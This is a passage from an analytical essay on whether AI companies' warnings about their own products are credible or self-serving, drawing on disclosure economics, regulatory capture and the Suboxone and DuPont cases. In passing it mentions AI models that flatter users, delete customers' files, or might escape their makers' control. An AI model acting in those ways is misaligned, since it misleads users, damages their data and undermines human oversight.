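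Wood lists nine studies, the earliest from 1942, in which speakers who defied expectations generally seemed more honest and were more persuasive. But she acknowledges that other researchers did not always find the effect, and suggests that some may have failed to create the expectation. In a 1968 study, a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but persuaded them as well as a speaker they knew nothing about. Wood also predicted that surprise would help little when a message was very far from what listeners already thought, because they would look for some reason other than the facts why the speaker would say it. Someone who considers human extinction by AI absurd may therefore conclude that an executive who predicts it must have a hidden motive.

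None of this shows that listeners are right to give extra credit, since the experimenters measured persuasion, not accuracy. More recent work suggests that the credit can make people careless. Gierth and Bromme (2020), in *Beware of vested interests*, gave participants a claim and a table of figures that supposedly supported it. The figures contradicted the claim, but in a form that people often misread. Participants interpreted the table better when a lobbyist was arguing for his company's product than when the same lobbyist was arguing against it. The difference did not appear with another kind of interested speaker, so the finding may be narrow. It still suggests that when a company criticises its own product, an admission that sounds honest may discourage listeners from checking the evidence.

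Advertisers know that people trust speakers with nothing to sell. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, advertising and public relations agencies often pay writers to pose online as delighted customers, and the writers add typing errors to look like ordinary people. A maker that knows listeners trust statements made against the speaker's own interest could likewise try to sound as if it had something to lose.

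### The case for extra credit

The argument for taking makers' warnings especially seriously has three steps:

1. If people believe that a product is dangerous, its maker loses sales, freedom from regulation and legal safety.
2. Makers therefore usually stay silent about the dangers of their products or deny them.
3. A maker that does warn about its own product therefore probably has evidence of the danger.

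History offers plenty of support for the claim that makers deny their products' dangers or stay silent about them. The usual examples are tobacco, lead and asbestos. Kayser-Bril adds the nuclear power industry, which he says always played down the risk or the size of reactor accidents. He also cites an early 2026 case in which Meta and YouTube were accused of designing addictive systems. The companies' experts argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products.

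Makers give many warnings about smaller dangers. Ladders carry stickers about falling, and medicines come with long lists of side effects. But these warnings protect the maker, which may otherwise lose a lawsuit to someone who gets hurt. Makers tend to stay silent mainly about dangers that could threaten the whole business.

If makers usually deny such dangers, a maker that announces one is doing something unusual. It may have found evidence that it could not in good conscience ignore, or, unlike most makers, it may lose little or even benefit from the announcement. Which explanation is right depends on whether the maker loses when people believe its warning.

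If a maker takes a real loss by warning about its own product, it probably believes the warning. But the loss would not show that the maker has evidence if it was only guessing about a product it had not yet built.

### When silence is bad news

Economists have shown that a maker can have good commercial reasons to publish unflattering facts. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it to buyers, but does not have to. They found that buyers will treat silence as bad news, so nearly every seller will disclose the product's quality.

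Suppose five companies make electric heaters that differ only in fire risk. In a year, the safest causes a fire in 1 home in 10,000, and the others in 2, 3, 4 and 5 homes in 10,000. Buyers know this range but not which heater has which rate. Each company has had an independent laboratory measure its heater's rate, and it can publish or withhold the certificate but cannot forge one.

If every company stays silent, buyers assume that each heater has the average risk, which is 3 in 10,000. The two safest heaters have lower risks than that, so their makers publish them. Buyers can then work out that the remaining heaters have risks of 3, 4 and 5, with an average of 4. The company with a risk of 3 now looks worse than it is, so it publishes too. The average for the last two is 4.5, so the company with a risk of 4 also publishes. Only the maker of the worst heater has nothing to gain by publishing,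 and buyers can infer from its silence that its risk is 5.

The company with a risk of 4 has told the public that its heater is more dangerous than three of the other four. It did so to sell more heaters, because buyers would otherwise have assumed something worse. An embarrassing admission is therefore not always against the speaker's interest. How much a company loses by an admission depends on what listeners would have believed without it, so a company whose customers already fear its product may lose little by confirming part of their fear.

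The result depends on several assumptions. Buyers must know that the companies have test results, since a company that has never tested its heater can stay silent without hiding anything. Publishing must cost little. Most importantly, buyers must be able to verify what a company says. Without the laboratory, every company, including the maker of the worst heater, could print "1 in 10,000" on the box, and buyers would learn to ignore the number. The maker of the safest heater would then gain nothing by printing it, and buyers could no longer infer anything from a company's silence.

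Many claims about AI are unverifiable in this way. Outsiders can sometimes check a narrow claim, such as whether a model can break into a particular program, but no laboratory can certify the probability that a future system will escape its makers' control. A company that calls that probability high cannot prove it, and one that says nothing may be hiding alarming results, have no results, or consider the question foolish.

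Sellers who cannot prove a claim can sometimes stake money on it. Grossman also studied warranties, which cost makers of bad products more than makers of good ones. A heater company that promises to pay for damage from any fire its heaters cause gives buyers a reason to trust it even without a certificate. Warranties do not work for the most extreme AI risks, because nobody could collect on a warranty against human extinction.

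When listeners can neither check a statement nor rely on a warranty, they have to consider what the speaker could lose by making it. The argument for giving a maker's warning about its own product extra credence then depends heavily on its first premise, that a maker loses when people believe its product is dangerous.

### A burger, a missile and a fast car

If a restaurant announces that one in twenty of its burgers gives people food poisoning, customers go elsewhere, a health inspector arrives, and people who fell ill last month call their lawyers. The danger falls on the customer, and it does nothing to make the burger more appealing. The public would be wise to believe a restaurant that made such an announcement without pressure from the authorities.

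A company can say that its own product is dangerous without acting against its interest. An arms maker can advertise a missile as lethal because killing is what the missile is for, and the company expects it to kill people other than the customer. Arms makers may never warn the public about their weapons, but they gladly tell their customers how deadly those weapons are. It would be against the same company's interest to admit that one missile in fifty explodes on the launcher, because it would lose orders.

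A car that can reach 300 kilometres an hour is a harder case, because it may well kill its driver. Warning buyers about a danger to themselves doesn't always reduce sales. Car companies advertise top speeds because some buyers want the speed and accept the danger that comes with it. A company can even warn that a car is too powerful for inexperienced drivers without putting off many customers, since most people who want such a car think they can handle it. Announcing that the brakes fail above 200 kilometres an hour would put off far more of them.

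Better brakes would make the car safer and easier to sell. A lower top speed would also make it safer, but would take away part of what the buyer is paying for. A warning about the brakes therefore counts against the car, while a warning about its speed also describes something buyers want.

Some dangers of AI products are defects, like bad brakes in a car, while others come from abilities that customers want, like a car's speed. A chatbot that invents legal cases has a defect, since lawyers don't want invented cases and the company would gladly prevent them if it could. Skill at finding security flaws is an ability customers want, because the same skill that could help a thief break into a bank's systems could help the bank find their weaknesses. If the maker warns that its model is dangerously good at finding flaws, the bank may become more interested in it.

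### Harm that falls on everyone

Some products do most of their damage to people who neither make nor buy them, which economists call external harm. Suppose a cleaning fluid saves each user $100 a year, but each user's share of the air pollution does $1,000 of damage a year, spread evenly over a million people. The user bears only a tenth of a cent of that damage. Even if he fully believes the maker's warning, he is almost $100 better off if he keeps buying, although his use leaves society $900 worse off. Some people would stop out of conscience, but the warning would not reduce sales the way the restaurant's announcement would, because customers could not protect themselves by going elsewhere.

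The maker may still lose money in other ways. A legislature could ban the fluid, or a court could make the maker pay for the damage, in which case admitting the damage would become very expensive. Neither will happen automatically, because people who each lose very little seldom organise to stop those who gain a lot, as Benjamin Friedman argued about defence spending. Whether the same warning is a statement against interest can therefore depend on whether a country lets victims sue.

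Human extinction differs from the poisoned burger, even though it would kill the customers along with everyone else. Someone who refuses the burger avoids the poison, but someone who cancels an AI subscription gives up a useful service and remains exposed to nearly all the risk, because one customer's fee makes almost no difference to whether the company builds its next model. Noah Smith's "Cursed Microwave" combines the two kinds of harm. The prospect of paralysis alone would make a selfish buyer refuse the microwave. But refusing it would do little to protect him from extinction if his neighbours were all buying one, so he would do better to call the FBI about that danger.

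A warning about extinction can therefore badly hurt an AI company if it leads governments to act, since a moratorium could do more damage to its business than cancelled subscriptions. The risk depends on how likely governments are to respond, how soon, and whether they would restrict the company more or less than its competitors. Warnings also affect sales less when they concern systems that do not exist yet, as many of the most serious ones do. A customer can believe that a model due in five years may be uncontrollable and still happily use the one on sale today.

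A warning about external harm that loses a maker no sales may not win any either, and a company with nothing to gain or lose gives listeners no special reason to distrust it. But it has not given up sales to earn their trust, as the restaurant has. An AI company that admits its assistant sometimes deletes customers' files is telling buyers about a fault they can avoid by choosing a competitor. If it says that its next model may be too powerful for anyone to control, buyers learn of a danger they can't avoid by switching, and also that the company's technology is advancing fast. The admission about the files is a statement against interest. The warning about the next model may be one too, but not simply because it concerns the company's own product.

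## How a maker can gain by calling its product dangerous

Sellers of protection profit from alarm because frightened people buy more protection. A company that warns about its own product can also gain, but less directly, because the obvious response to a dangerous product is to avoid it. Critics of AI developers have suggested five ways this could happen. The warning may make the product look powerful, lead to rules that hurt competitors, make the company seem honest, distract people from harm the company is already doing, or make people curious about something they cannot have. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others, and whether each one works depends on the audience.

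### Danger as proof of power

Serazio thinks that warnings about AI's dangers make it look powerful to investors. He argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause human extinction. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who supports open-source AI, says that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investors, because anything able to destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes a BBC article in which the linguist Emily Bender called the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

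Warnings about jobs are the clearest example. As Parmy Olson recalls in The Straits Times, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2026 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Office workers would bear that harm, while employers who buy the product might get the same work done for less. The warning can therefore serve as an advertisement even to employers who believe it.

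Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" describes critics who advertise a technology by accident. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their sellers claim, gives the example of software that supposedly detects people's emotions. Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon worried that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. The paper objects that this worry assumes the sellers' claims are true. A ban on those grounds would support their claim that the software works, and might speed up its use wherever the ban did not apply. Vice's podcast episode on Vinsel's idea, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, applies it to predictions that AI will launch nuclear weapons. When an AI company makes such a prediction, critics who repeat it also repeat the company's claim about how powerful its product is.

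A true story can mislead people in this way if the company leaves something out. AI companies publish "system cards", reports on how they trained and tested a model and what went wrong. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), OpenAI's card for GPT-4 described an alarming episode from testing but left out the testers' prompts and interventions. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and others have retold such accounts to large audiences. The magazine suggests that companies volunteer them because they are better advertising than money can buy. Whatever OpenAI intended, readers who do not know that people helped the model will think it was more capable and wilful than it was. True stories about avalanches elsewhere misled Friedman's skiers in the same way.

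Danger attracts buyers or investors only if it comes from an ability they want. They must also be unable to measure that ability more directly, since a customer who can try the product has little need to infer its power from a warning. And they must not take the harm too literally, since an investor who fully believed that a company's next model would kill everyone would not expect a return. The company gains from people who believe in the power but either doubt the harm or expect it to fall on others. A maker of missile defences does not have this problem, because its best customers fully believe its warnings.

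A distant danger helps the maker more than a near one. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, uses "deep hype" for promises too vague and distant to check now. An exaggerated claim about a narrowly defined technology such as insulin soon fails because the technology has a specific use. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, has no agreed definition or date, so its promoters can keep attention and investment for much longer. The paper includes the risk of extinction among the uncertainties that sustain the promise. This theoretical paper interprets what AI leaders have said but does not test whether their statements affected investment.

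Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) asked in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* whether talk of extinction causes investment in AI, and concluded that there is no evidence that it does. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, while warnings about extinction were becoming common. They suggest a simpler explanation for both trends, which is that ChatGPT showed investors a product people wanted, and the rush to develop more such systems then worried researchers. Risto Uuk has an interest in the answer because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development. The explanation is still plausible, since investors could judge by ChatGPT itself.

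But funding totals cannot rule out a smaller effect of warnings on investment. Researchers would have to show investors the same company with and without the warning and compare how much they offered. They would also do better to study models that nobody outside the company has seen, because a warning can add most to the value of those, and much of an AI company's share price depends on them. Customers can already test today's models, and investors can read the sales figures.

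### Rules that cost competitors more

In June 2026 Daily Sabah reported that David Sacks, a former top AI adviser to the Trump administration, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors. The French AI researcher Yann LeCun has made similar arguments. Ng says that companies training large models have pushed governments to put heavy burdens on their competitors, including developers of open models, which anyone can download. A rule that raises a company's costs can still raise its profits if it raises its competitors' costs by more.

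Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when this happens. They considered an industry with one large company, which sets the price, and many small ones that follow it. Suppose they all charge $100 a year for an AI service, and a new law then requires safety tests that cost the large company $2 per customer and the small ones $10. The small companies cannot supply as much at the old price, so the price rises. It does not rise by the full $10, because some customers would give up the service. If it rises by $5, the large company pays $2 more and collects $5 more, and so earns an extra $3 on each customer it keeps. If the tests had cost it $6 per customer, it would have lost $1. With its sales unchanged, the large company therefore gains from the law when:

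rise in market price > rise in its own cost per customer

How far the price rises depends largely on the customers. If they have no good substitute, the price rises by most of the small companies' extra cost. If they would all leave at the slightest increase, the price cannot rise, and the large company just pays for the tests.

Salop and Scheffman point out that raising competitors' costs is safer than predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until its competitors close. The large company loses money immediately, and faster than its smaller competitors because it sells more, while the profits it hopes for may never come. Raising competitors' costs can be profitable immediately, even if none of them closes. For example, a compulsory product standard might shut competitors out while costing the large company almost nothing. Where newcomers cannot easily enter the market,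 a rule that burdens every company equally can sometimes raise the whole industry's profits.

A company that wants such a rule also needs a respectable reason for it. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle recalls taking a government job in 1976 reviewing proposed regulations, expecting to save businesses from needless costs. He found that industry representatives did not always object to costly rules, and that some feared he would get rid of them. His title refers to laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for them because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they could then sell liquor without competition from the bars. Yandle's earliest example is Magna Carta, in which London's weavers obtained a clause requiring all cloth woven in the kingdom to match the London measure.

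In the AI version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear the technology, and the bootleggers are large developers that can afford to comply with the rules. Yandle's bootleggers never had to say that liquor was dangerous, because the Baptists said it for them, but an AI company that warns about its own models plays both parts. Its warning can still be sincere, since the researchers who fear extinction and the shareholders who would like fewer competitors may be different people.

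A warning can raise a company's profits in this way only if legislators believe it, pass a law because of it, and write the law so that it hurts competitors more. The company can lobby at each stage but controls none of them. A burglar-alarm salesman, by contrast, needs to convince only one household to make a sale. The law may also mainly burden the company that asked for it, because the most alarming predictions are about the most powerful models, and a legislator who believes those predictions will naturally start by regulating the companies that build such models. A small competitor with a weaker model may not be regulated at all.

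The companies' own proposals do not settle the matter. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that OpenAI has lobbied against several AI safety laws, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to profit from regulation. Anthropic proposed a worldwide system for temporarily suspending work on the most advanced AI, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. A pause would keep competitors from catching up, but it would also stop Anthropic from releasing a better model. According to Daily Sabah, most observers think the condition is almost impossible to meet soon, so Anthropic could make the offer without much risk to its business. The accusers also have interests of their own. Ng says he strongly favours open source, which strict rules might restrict.

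### Credit for honesty

Olson thinks AI executives gain credibility when they warn about their own products. In the same way, a hotel that admits its rooms are small will sound more honest when it praises its location. She writes in The Straits Times that studies going back to the 1940s show that acknowledging an argument's weaknesses can make it more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical people. Her main example is Sam Altman. In his twenties he told a Wall Street Journal reporter all about the privacy risks of his first start-up's main product, and he later told a US Senate hearing that AI could "go quite wrong".

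Researchers call a message "two-sided" if it gives both the good and bad points of something. In 2006 the marketing scholar Martin Eisend combined the results of earlier experiments on two-sided advertisements. He found that admitting a fault generally makes an advertiser more credible, and that the effect on buyers depends partly on how much bad news the advertisement contains and how important the fault is to them. If a hotel admits that its rooms are small, many guests will accept that for a good location. A hotel that admitted its fire escapes were blocked might seem equally honest, but guests would stay away.

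By this standard, a prediction of human extinction should be a terrible advertisement, but it might still work if listeners treat it as a sign of the speaker's character and think little about the danger itself. Ng describes executives who present themselves as saviours, telling customers that competitors' AI is dangerous and theirs will be safe. Gary Marcus suspects a similar motive behind the companies' talk of slowing down. He told Daily Sabah that it "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to placate a public now hostile to AI before the companies sell shares. If he is right, a company might use a warning to reduce public hostility, although the warning could also increase it.

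A company's candour wins trust only while it looks voluntary. Laws such as California's SB 53, which created transparency requirements for AI companies, leave less room for a company to impress people by disclosing more than it must. Candour also stops winning trust once people see it as a sales technique, and by late 2026 many commentators were describing it as one. A locksmith who warns of burglars has less of this problem, because customers who know he wants to sell locks may still buy one if they believe there are burglars around.

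*Safety Nudges* (2026) suggests another way warnings can increase trust. Participants used a chatbot with a software extension that alerted them to risks in its answers. Afterwards they thought the chatbot was less consistently correct, but their overall trust in AI chatbots did not fall correspondingly. Four of the five participants whose trust rose gave as a reason either that the extension reassured them or that it had not flagged the answers they received. Five people are too few to prove much, and the warnings concerned particular answers. Still, if a company warns loudly about some dangers, its customers may assume there are no others.

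Judging by Olson's argument and Eisend's research, admitting tolerable faults probably helps a company persuade sceptical buyers, such as a bank deciding which AI supplier to trust with its data. Neither shows that a company benefits from admitting that its product might kill its customers, and Eisend's results suggest that such a serious admission would do the company more harm than good.

### Distraction from present harms

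A company accused of causing harm may prefer to talk about a future catastrophe. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies escaped stricter laws this way, and his evidence is the order of events. In early 2023 politicians were debating discrimination, deepfakes and false information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. In March some executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the statement's words and praising the voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed. A few months later, Kayser-Bril says, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

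Kayser-Bril adds that official lists of AI risks, such as one from the US government in 2016 and one from the Commission in 2021, had not mentioned the collapse of society. He also accuses Musk of using the same trick in 2013, by promoting the hyperloop, an imaginary capsule transport system, to stop plans for a high-speed railway in California. He doubts that the AI executives met in secret to agree on a strategy. He thinks it more likely that they noticed how well talk of extinction worked and kept doing it.

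Others make the same complaint without relying on the order of events. Bender says the companies point to a machine that might destroy humanity so that people will ignore environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, told Daily Sabah that "the real danger is not in the future" but in lost jobs, more surveillance and the concentration of power.

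Swoboda and colleagues divide the argument into two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, turns public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that these effects distract people from the harm AI is doing now. They reply that executives are not the only people giving the warning, since academics, politicians and civil society groups signed the same statement in May 2023. They also deny that extra investment must come at the expense of work on present problems, because some of it could fund that work.

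The idea that warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms has failed a large test, at least as a claim about psychology. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its possible benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants worried much more about the present harms, whichever headlines they saw.

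Critics can answer that their complaint was about governments. A person can worry about both deepfakes and extinction, but a parliamentary committee that spends its session on extinction has less time for deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the idea that individuals are distracted, but says they leave open what happens to official agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

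Kayser-Bril's chronology is more relevant evidence because it is about governments, but it is weak. ChatGPT's success in early 2023 could explain both why politicians began to discuss extinction and why companies lobbied harder against the Act. The EU also adopted the Act in 2024, so the warnings did not prevent a law about present harms, though they may have helped weaken it. For stronger evidence, researchers would have to compare committee agendas or draft laws from before and after the warnings and account for everything else that had changed.

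This gain depends on which danger people think about. A maker of burglar alarms wants people to think about burglary, the danger that its product prevents. An AI company that hopes to distract people needs them to think about something other than the harms it may have to pay for, such as a biased hiring program whose rejected applicants can sue. Extinction suits this purpose better than most dangers because nobody can yet sue over it.

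### The appeal of forbidden things

A warning can make people want something more. In 1996 the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack found that warning labels on violent television programmes made people more interested in watching them. Psychologists explain such results by reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be limiting one's freedom.

Television viewers risk little by ignoring a warning label, because they decide alone and can switch off a program they dislike. A teenager who tries a chatbot because adults have called it dangerous is in much the same position. A hospital choosing software is more constrained, because it has lawyers and security staff, and someone could lose their job if the purchase goes badly. The label on a violent film also concerns only its effects on the viewer, whereas a warning about extinction concerns everyone.

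The closest evidence on AI suggests that a warning can instead make a product less appealing. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that tended to flatter people, who discussed a real dilemma from their own lives with it. A label saying only that they were talking to an AI made no detectable difference. Labels that disclosed the flattery, with or without a description of its effects, lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their stated likelihood of returning to it. Likelihood of returning fell by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations, which is small compared with the variation among participants. The labels did little to stop the chatbot's advice from swaying people.

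Those labels described a defect, and flattery is less exciting than violence. A model that a company withholds for being too capable is more like the forbidden film. Olson writes that when OpenAI held back a model called GPT-2 in 2019, the eventual release led to nothing except greater curiosity about what the company was building. This is her impression, not a measurement, but it fits the theory better than the chatbot experiment does.

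Altman similarly called Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that restricting the model to a few organisations while warning about its hacking ability was "clearly incredible marketing". He compared Anthropic to someone who says he has built a bomb and was about to drop it on your head, then offers you a shelter for $100 million. With this comparison, he accused Anthropic of selling a remedy as well as attracting attention. Fast Company reports that OpenAI released its own security tool soon afterwards and restricted access to it.

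OpenAI's decision is poor evidence about why either company acted, though it looks hypocritical. A competitor would copy restricted releases if they are good marketing, but it would also restrict a model that finds security flaws if such models really are dangerous in the wrong hands. Altman also had a commercial reason to belittle Anthropic's model.

A memo to OpenAI's staff is a little more informative because it was not meant for customers. In it, Denise Dresser, the company's chief revenue officer, described Anthropic's story as "built on fear", restriction and the belief that a small elite should control AI. She predicted that OpenAI's "positive message will win over time". Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, published these passages. Dresser was trying to encourage her colleagues, so her prediction may have been too optimistic. But she evidently did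 not tell them that fear was the best way to sell AI.

A company that makes people want a model by withholding it earns nothing from most of them until it releases the model or sells them something else. A locksmith doesn't have this problem, because he can sell a lock to everyone he frightens.

### What decides whether alarm pays

A maker's interest in alarm is the sum of these gains minus the losses that the same beliefs cause:

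interest in alarm = (impression of power + burdens on competitors + trust + distraction + curiosity) − (lost sales + regulation + liability + public hostility)

Nobody has figures for most of these terms, so the expression cannot be used to work out whether a particular AI company gains. It is useful for checking that an argument counts both gains and losses. Critics list the five gains and defenders point to angry voters, but neither is enough to establish whether raising alarm helps or hurts a company overall.

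A seller of protection usually has little to lose by frightening people. A maker of burglar alarms faces no lawsuits or public anger over burglaries, so it almost always gains when people fear them more. It may lose if people become so frightened that they think no alarm could help, but few salesmen run that risk.

An AI company that calls its product dangerous can also suffer serious losses. In April 2026, according to a criminal complaint described by Platformer, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and then threatened to kill everyone at OpenAI's headquarters. A few days earlier, someone had fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre. Platformer also reported that month that Maine was about to become the first state to temporarily ban building data centres. Some opponents of data centres care mainly about electricity and land, so executives'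 warnings are at most one cause of these events. Liability is easier to trace to a company's own words, because a victim's lawyer can quote an old warning to show that the company knew of the danger.

Whether a maker gains or loses more by calling its product dangerous depends heavily on the audience. Investors and corporate buyers can reward a company whose product seems powerful, while legislators, jurors and neighbours of data centres can impose most of the losses. The kind of danger also matters, since some customers want a model that is good at hacking but few want one that flatters them. The effect of a new law depends on the company's market position, since the same testing rule might protect a rich company and ruin a poor one.

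The likelihood of government action can by itself turn a warning from a gain into a loss. Suppose a warning brings an AI company $300 million a year through the five gains, and a strict law would cost it $3 billion a year. If the warning raises the chance of such a law by 2 percentage points, the expected cost is $60 million and the company comes out $240 million ahead. If it raises the chance by 20 points, the expected cost is $600 million and the company loses $300 million. The company breaks even at 10 points. The same warning could therefore help the company under a government that dislikes regulation but hurt it under one that is ready to act.

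Mild alarm about a product may suggest that it is powerful, while severe alarm may lead to a ban. A company that exaggerated purely for profit would stop at the point where people were impressed but governments were not yet ready to act. Predictions of extinction seem to go well past that point if people take them literally, but they may work as a milder warning if most people only half believe them. A protection seller has less reason to hold back, because more fear usually brings more sales.

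Profit can influence what executives say even if they don't calculate any of this. Ng has seen people begin with mild statements about AI's dangers, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist over time. He thinks that after a few such steps, the wish to be consistent keeps them going. If listeners rewarded stronger statements, a whole industry could exaggerate a threat in this way even if every member were sincere. Ng admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he therefore prefers to argue about the effects of policies.

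The same process should soften the warnings once they hurt the maker more than they help it. After the attack on his house, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" about AI. In the same post he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

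## Makers who also sell the remedy

Sam Altman describes a man with a bomb who also sells a shelter. The man is responsible for the danger, like the maker of a car with bad brakes, and he earns more when people fear it, like a locksmith. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Tilly (1985) calls someone who "produces both the danger and, at a price, the shield against it" a racketeer.

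Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist writing about the rulers who built the European states, argued that a government runs a protection racket to the extent that the threats it guards against are imaginary or result from its own actions. For Tilly, a legitimate protector provides protection that people need and has little control over whether the danger appears. The protector's claim to legitimacy is stronger if he charges no more than his competitors. Tilly borrowed a measure of the racketeer's profit from the economic historian Frederic Lane. If a prince can hold off enemies for 50 million pounds and collects 75 million in taxes to do it, the other 25 million is tribute.

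Tilly admitted that his essay contained hardly any evidence. He also thought racketeers and legitimate protectors differed only in degree, since a mobster may be a brothel's best defence against the police. Taken literally, his definition of a racketeer covers some respectable businesses, such as a company that makes both wood stoves and carbon monoxide alarms, because it produces a danger and sells protection against it. But the company cannot direct the gas into the homes of people who refuse the alarm, whereas a mobster chooses whose windows to break, and breaks them so that other shopkeepers will pay. The stove company also sells both products openly, and its customers can buy their alarms elsewhere.

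Even so, selling the remedy gives an honest company a reason not to remove the danger. Suppose the stove company makes $30 on each alarm and could redesign its stoves, at $10 each, to give off almost no gas. Buyers cannot see the difference, so they will not pay more for the cleaner stove. The redesign would cost this company $40 for every customer who would have bought both products, compared with $10 for a company that made only stoves. Lawsuits and safety rules may still force the change. Without them, the company that sells alarms has more to gain by warning people about the gas than by removing it.

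### The Suboxone tablets

In 2012 the British company Reckitt Benckiser told the American authorities that its own Suboxone tablets were a danger to children. Suboxone treats opioid addiction and contains buprenorphine, itself a powerful opioid. Reckitt had sold the tablets in the United States since 2002 through a subsidiary that later became a separate company, Indivior. By 2012 other companies were preparing cheap generic tablets, and Reckitt had a newer, patented version, a film that dissolves under the tongue.

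On 25 September 2012 the subsidiary petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It claimed that it had discontinued the tablet "due to safety concerns", because children were more likely to swallow tablets by accident than film in sealed pouches. A generic company wins approval by showing that its drug matches one the FDA has already approved, but the FDA cannot approve a copy of a drug that was withdrawn for safety reasons. If the agency had accepted Reckitt's reason, it would have had to keep the generic tablets off the market.

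Moving patients to the film would help Reckitt even if the petition failed. A pharmacist can usually fill a prescription for a brand-name tablet with a generic tablet, but cannot substitute a tablet for a film. Suppose Reckitt makes $1,000 a year on each of 100 tablet patients, and that if it withdraws the tablet, 80 will switch to the film at the same profit and 20 will go elsewhere. While it has no competition, withdrawing the tablet costs it $20,000 a year. Once generics arrive, it might keep only 15 patients by continuing to sell the tablet, and would make $15,000 a year instead of the $80,000 it would make by withdrawing it. The company would therefore profit from announcing the tablet's danger to children only once generics arrive, although the danger is the same before and after.

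The FDA rejected the petition in February 2013 and approved the first generic tablets the same day. It found that Reckitt had not withdrawn the tablets for safety reasons. It also said the announcement had come suspiciously close to when generics were expected to arrive, and it referred the question of unfair competition to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Reckitt kept selling the tablets until that March, about six months after calling them unsafe.

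The criminal case concerned a different claim. In October 2012 the company wanted MassHealth, Massachusetts's public health insurance programme, to pay for the film more widely. According to the Department of Justice's *Indivior Solutions Pleads Guilty To Felony Charge*, the company sent officials false data indicating that children in the state took the film by accident less often than any other buprenorphine drug. Soon afterwards MassHealth announced it would provide the film to patients with children under six. Indivior Solutions, which employed the sales staff, pleaded guilty in July 2020 to making false statements. A month earlier Indivior's former chief executive, Shaun Thaxter, had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, which the Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Indivior’s Chief Executive Officer Pleads Guilty* describes as causing the sale of a misbranded drug.

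The Indivior companies agreed to pay about $600 million: $289 million for the criminal case, $300 million for civil claims and $10 million for the FTC's claims. Reckitt had agreed to pay $1.4 billion in 2019. Including payments by two former executives, the total was more than $2 billion, according to the Department of Justice. The government claimed that the petition was a device to delay generics, but no court ruled on that claim because it was part of the civil settlement.

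The FTC also imposed conditions aimed at this kind of warning. If Indivior files another such petition, it must notify the FTC and give both agencies all the relevant studies and data. It also agreed not to withdraw a drug after winning approval for a new one with the same active ingredient, so it can no longer use a warning to push patients towards a replacement. Indivior may still warn the public that one of its drugs is dangerous.

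Reckitt did not invent the hazard, since small children can die from swallowing an opioid. The false data from the company that pleaded guilty exaggerated the safety of the film, which it was selling as the remedy. The company did not admit to lying about the tablet.

### Refrigerants and cigarettes

DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if credible evidence showed they were harmful, then spent years opposing regulation. In 1986, when the danger was beyond serious doubt, it began to support international limits, and in 1987 governments agreed to the first cuts under the Montreal Protocol.

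DuPont stood to profit from a phase-out of CFCs. They were a small part of its business, and many companies could make them cheaply. The substitutes DuPont was developing cost several times as much, so customers would not buy them while CFCs remained on sale. A treaty that restricted every producer would create a market for the substitutes, and few competitors could match DuPont's research. Such a treaty would raise competitors' costs, a strategy Salop and Scheffman described, but it would also create customers for a new product.

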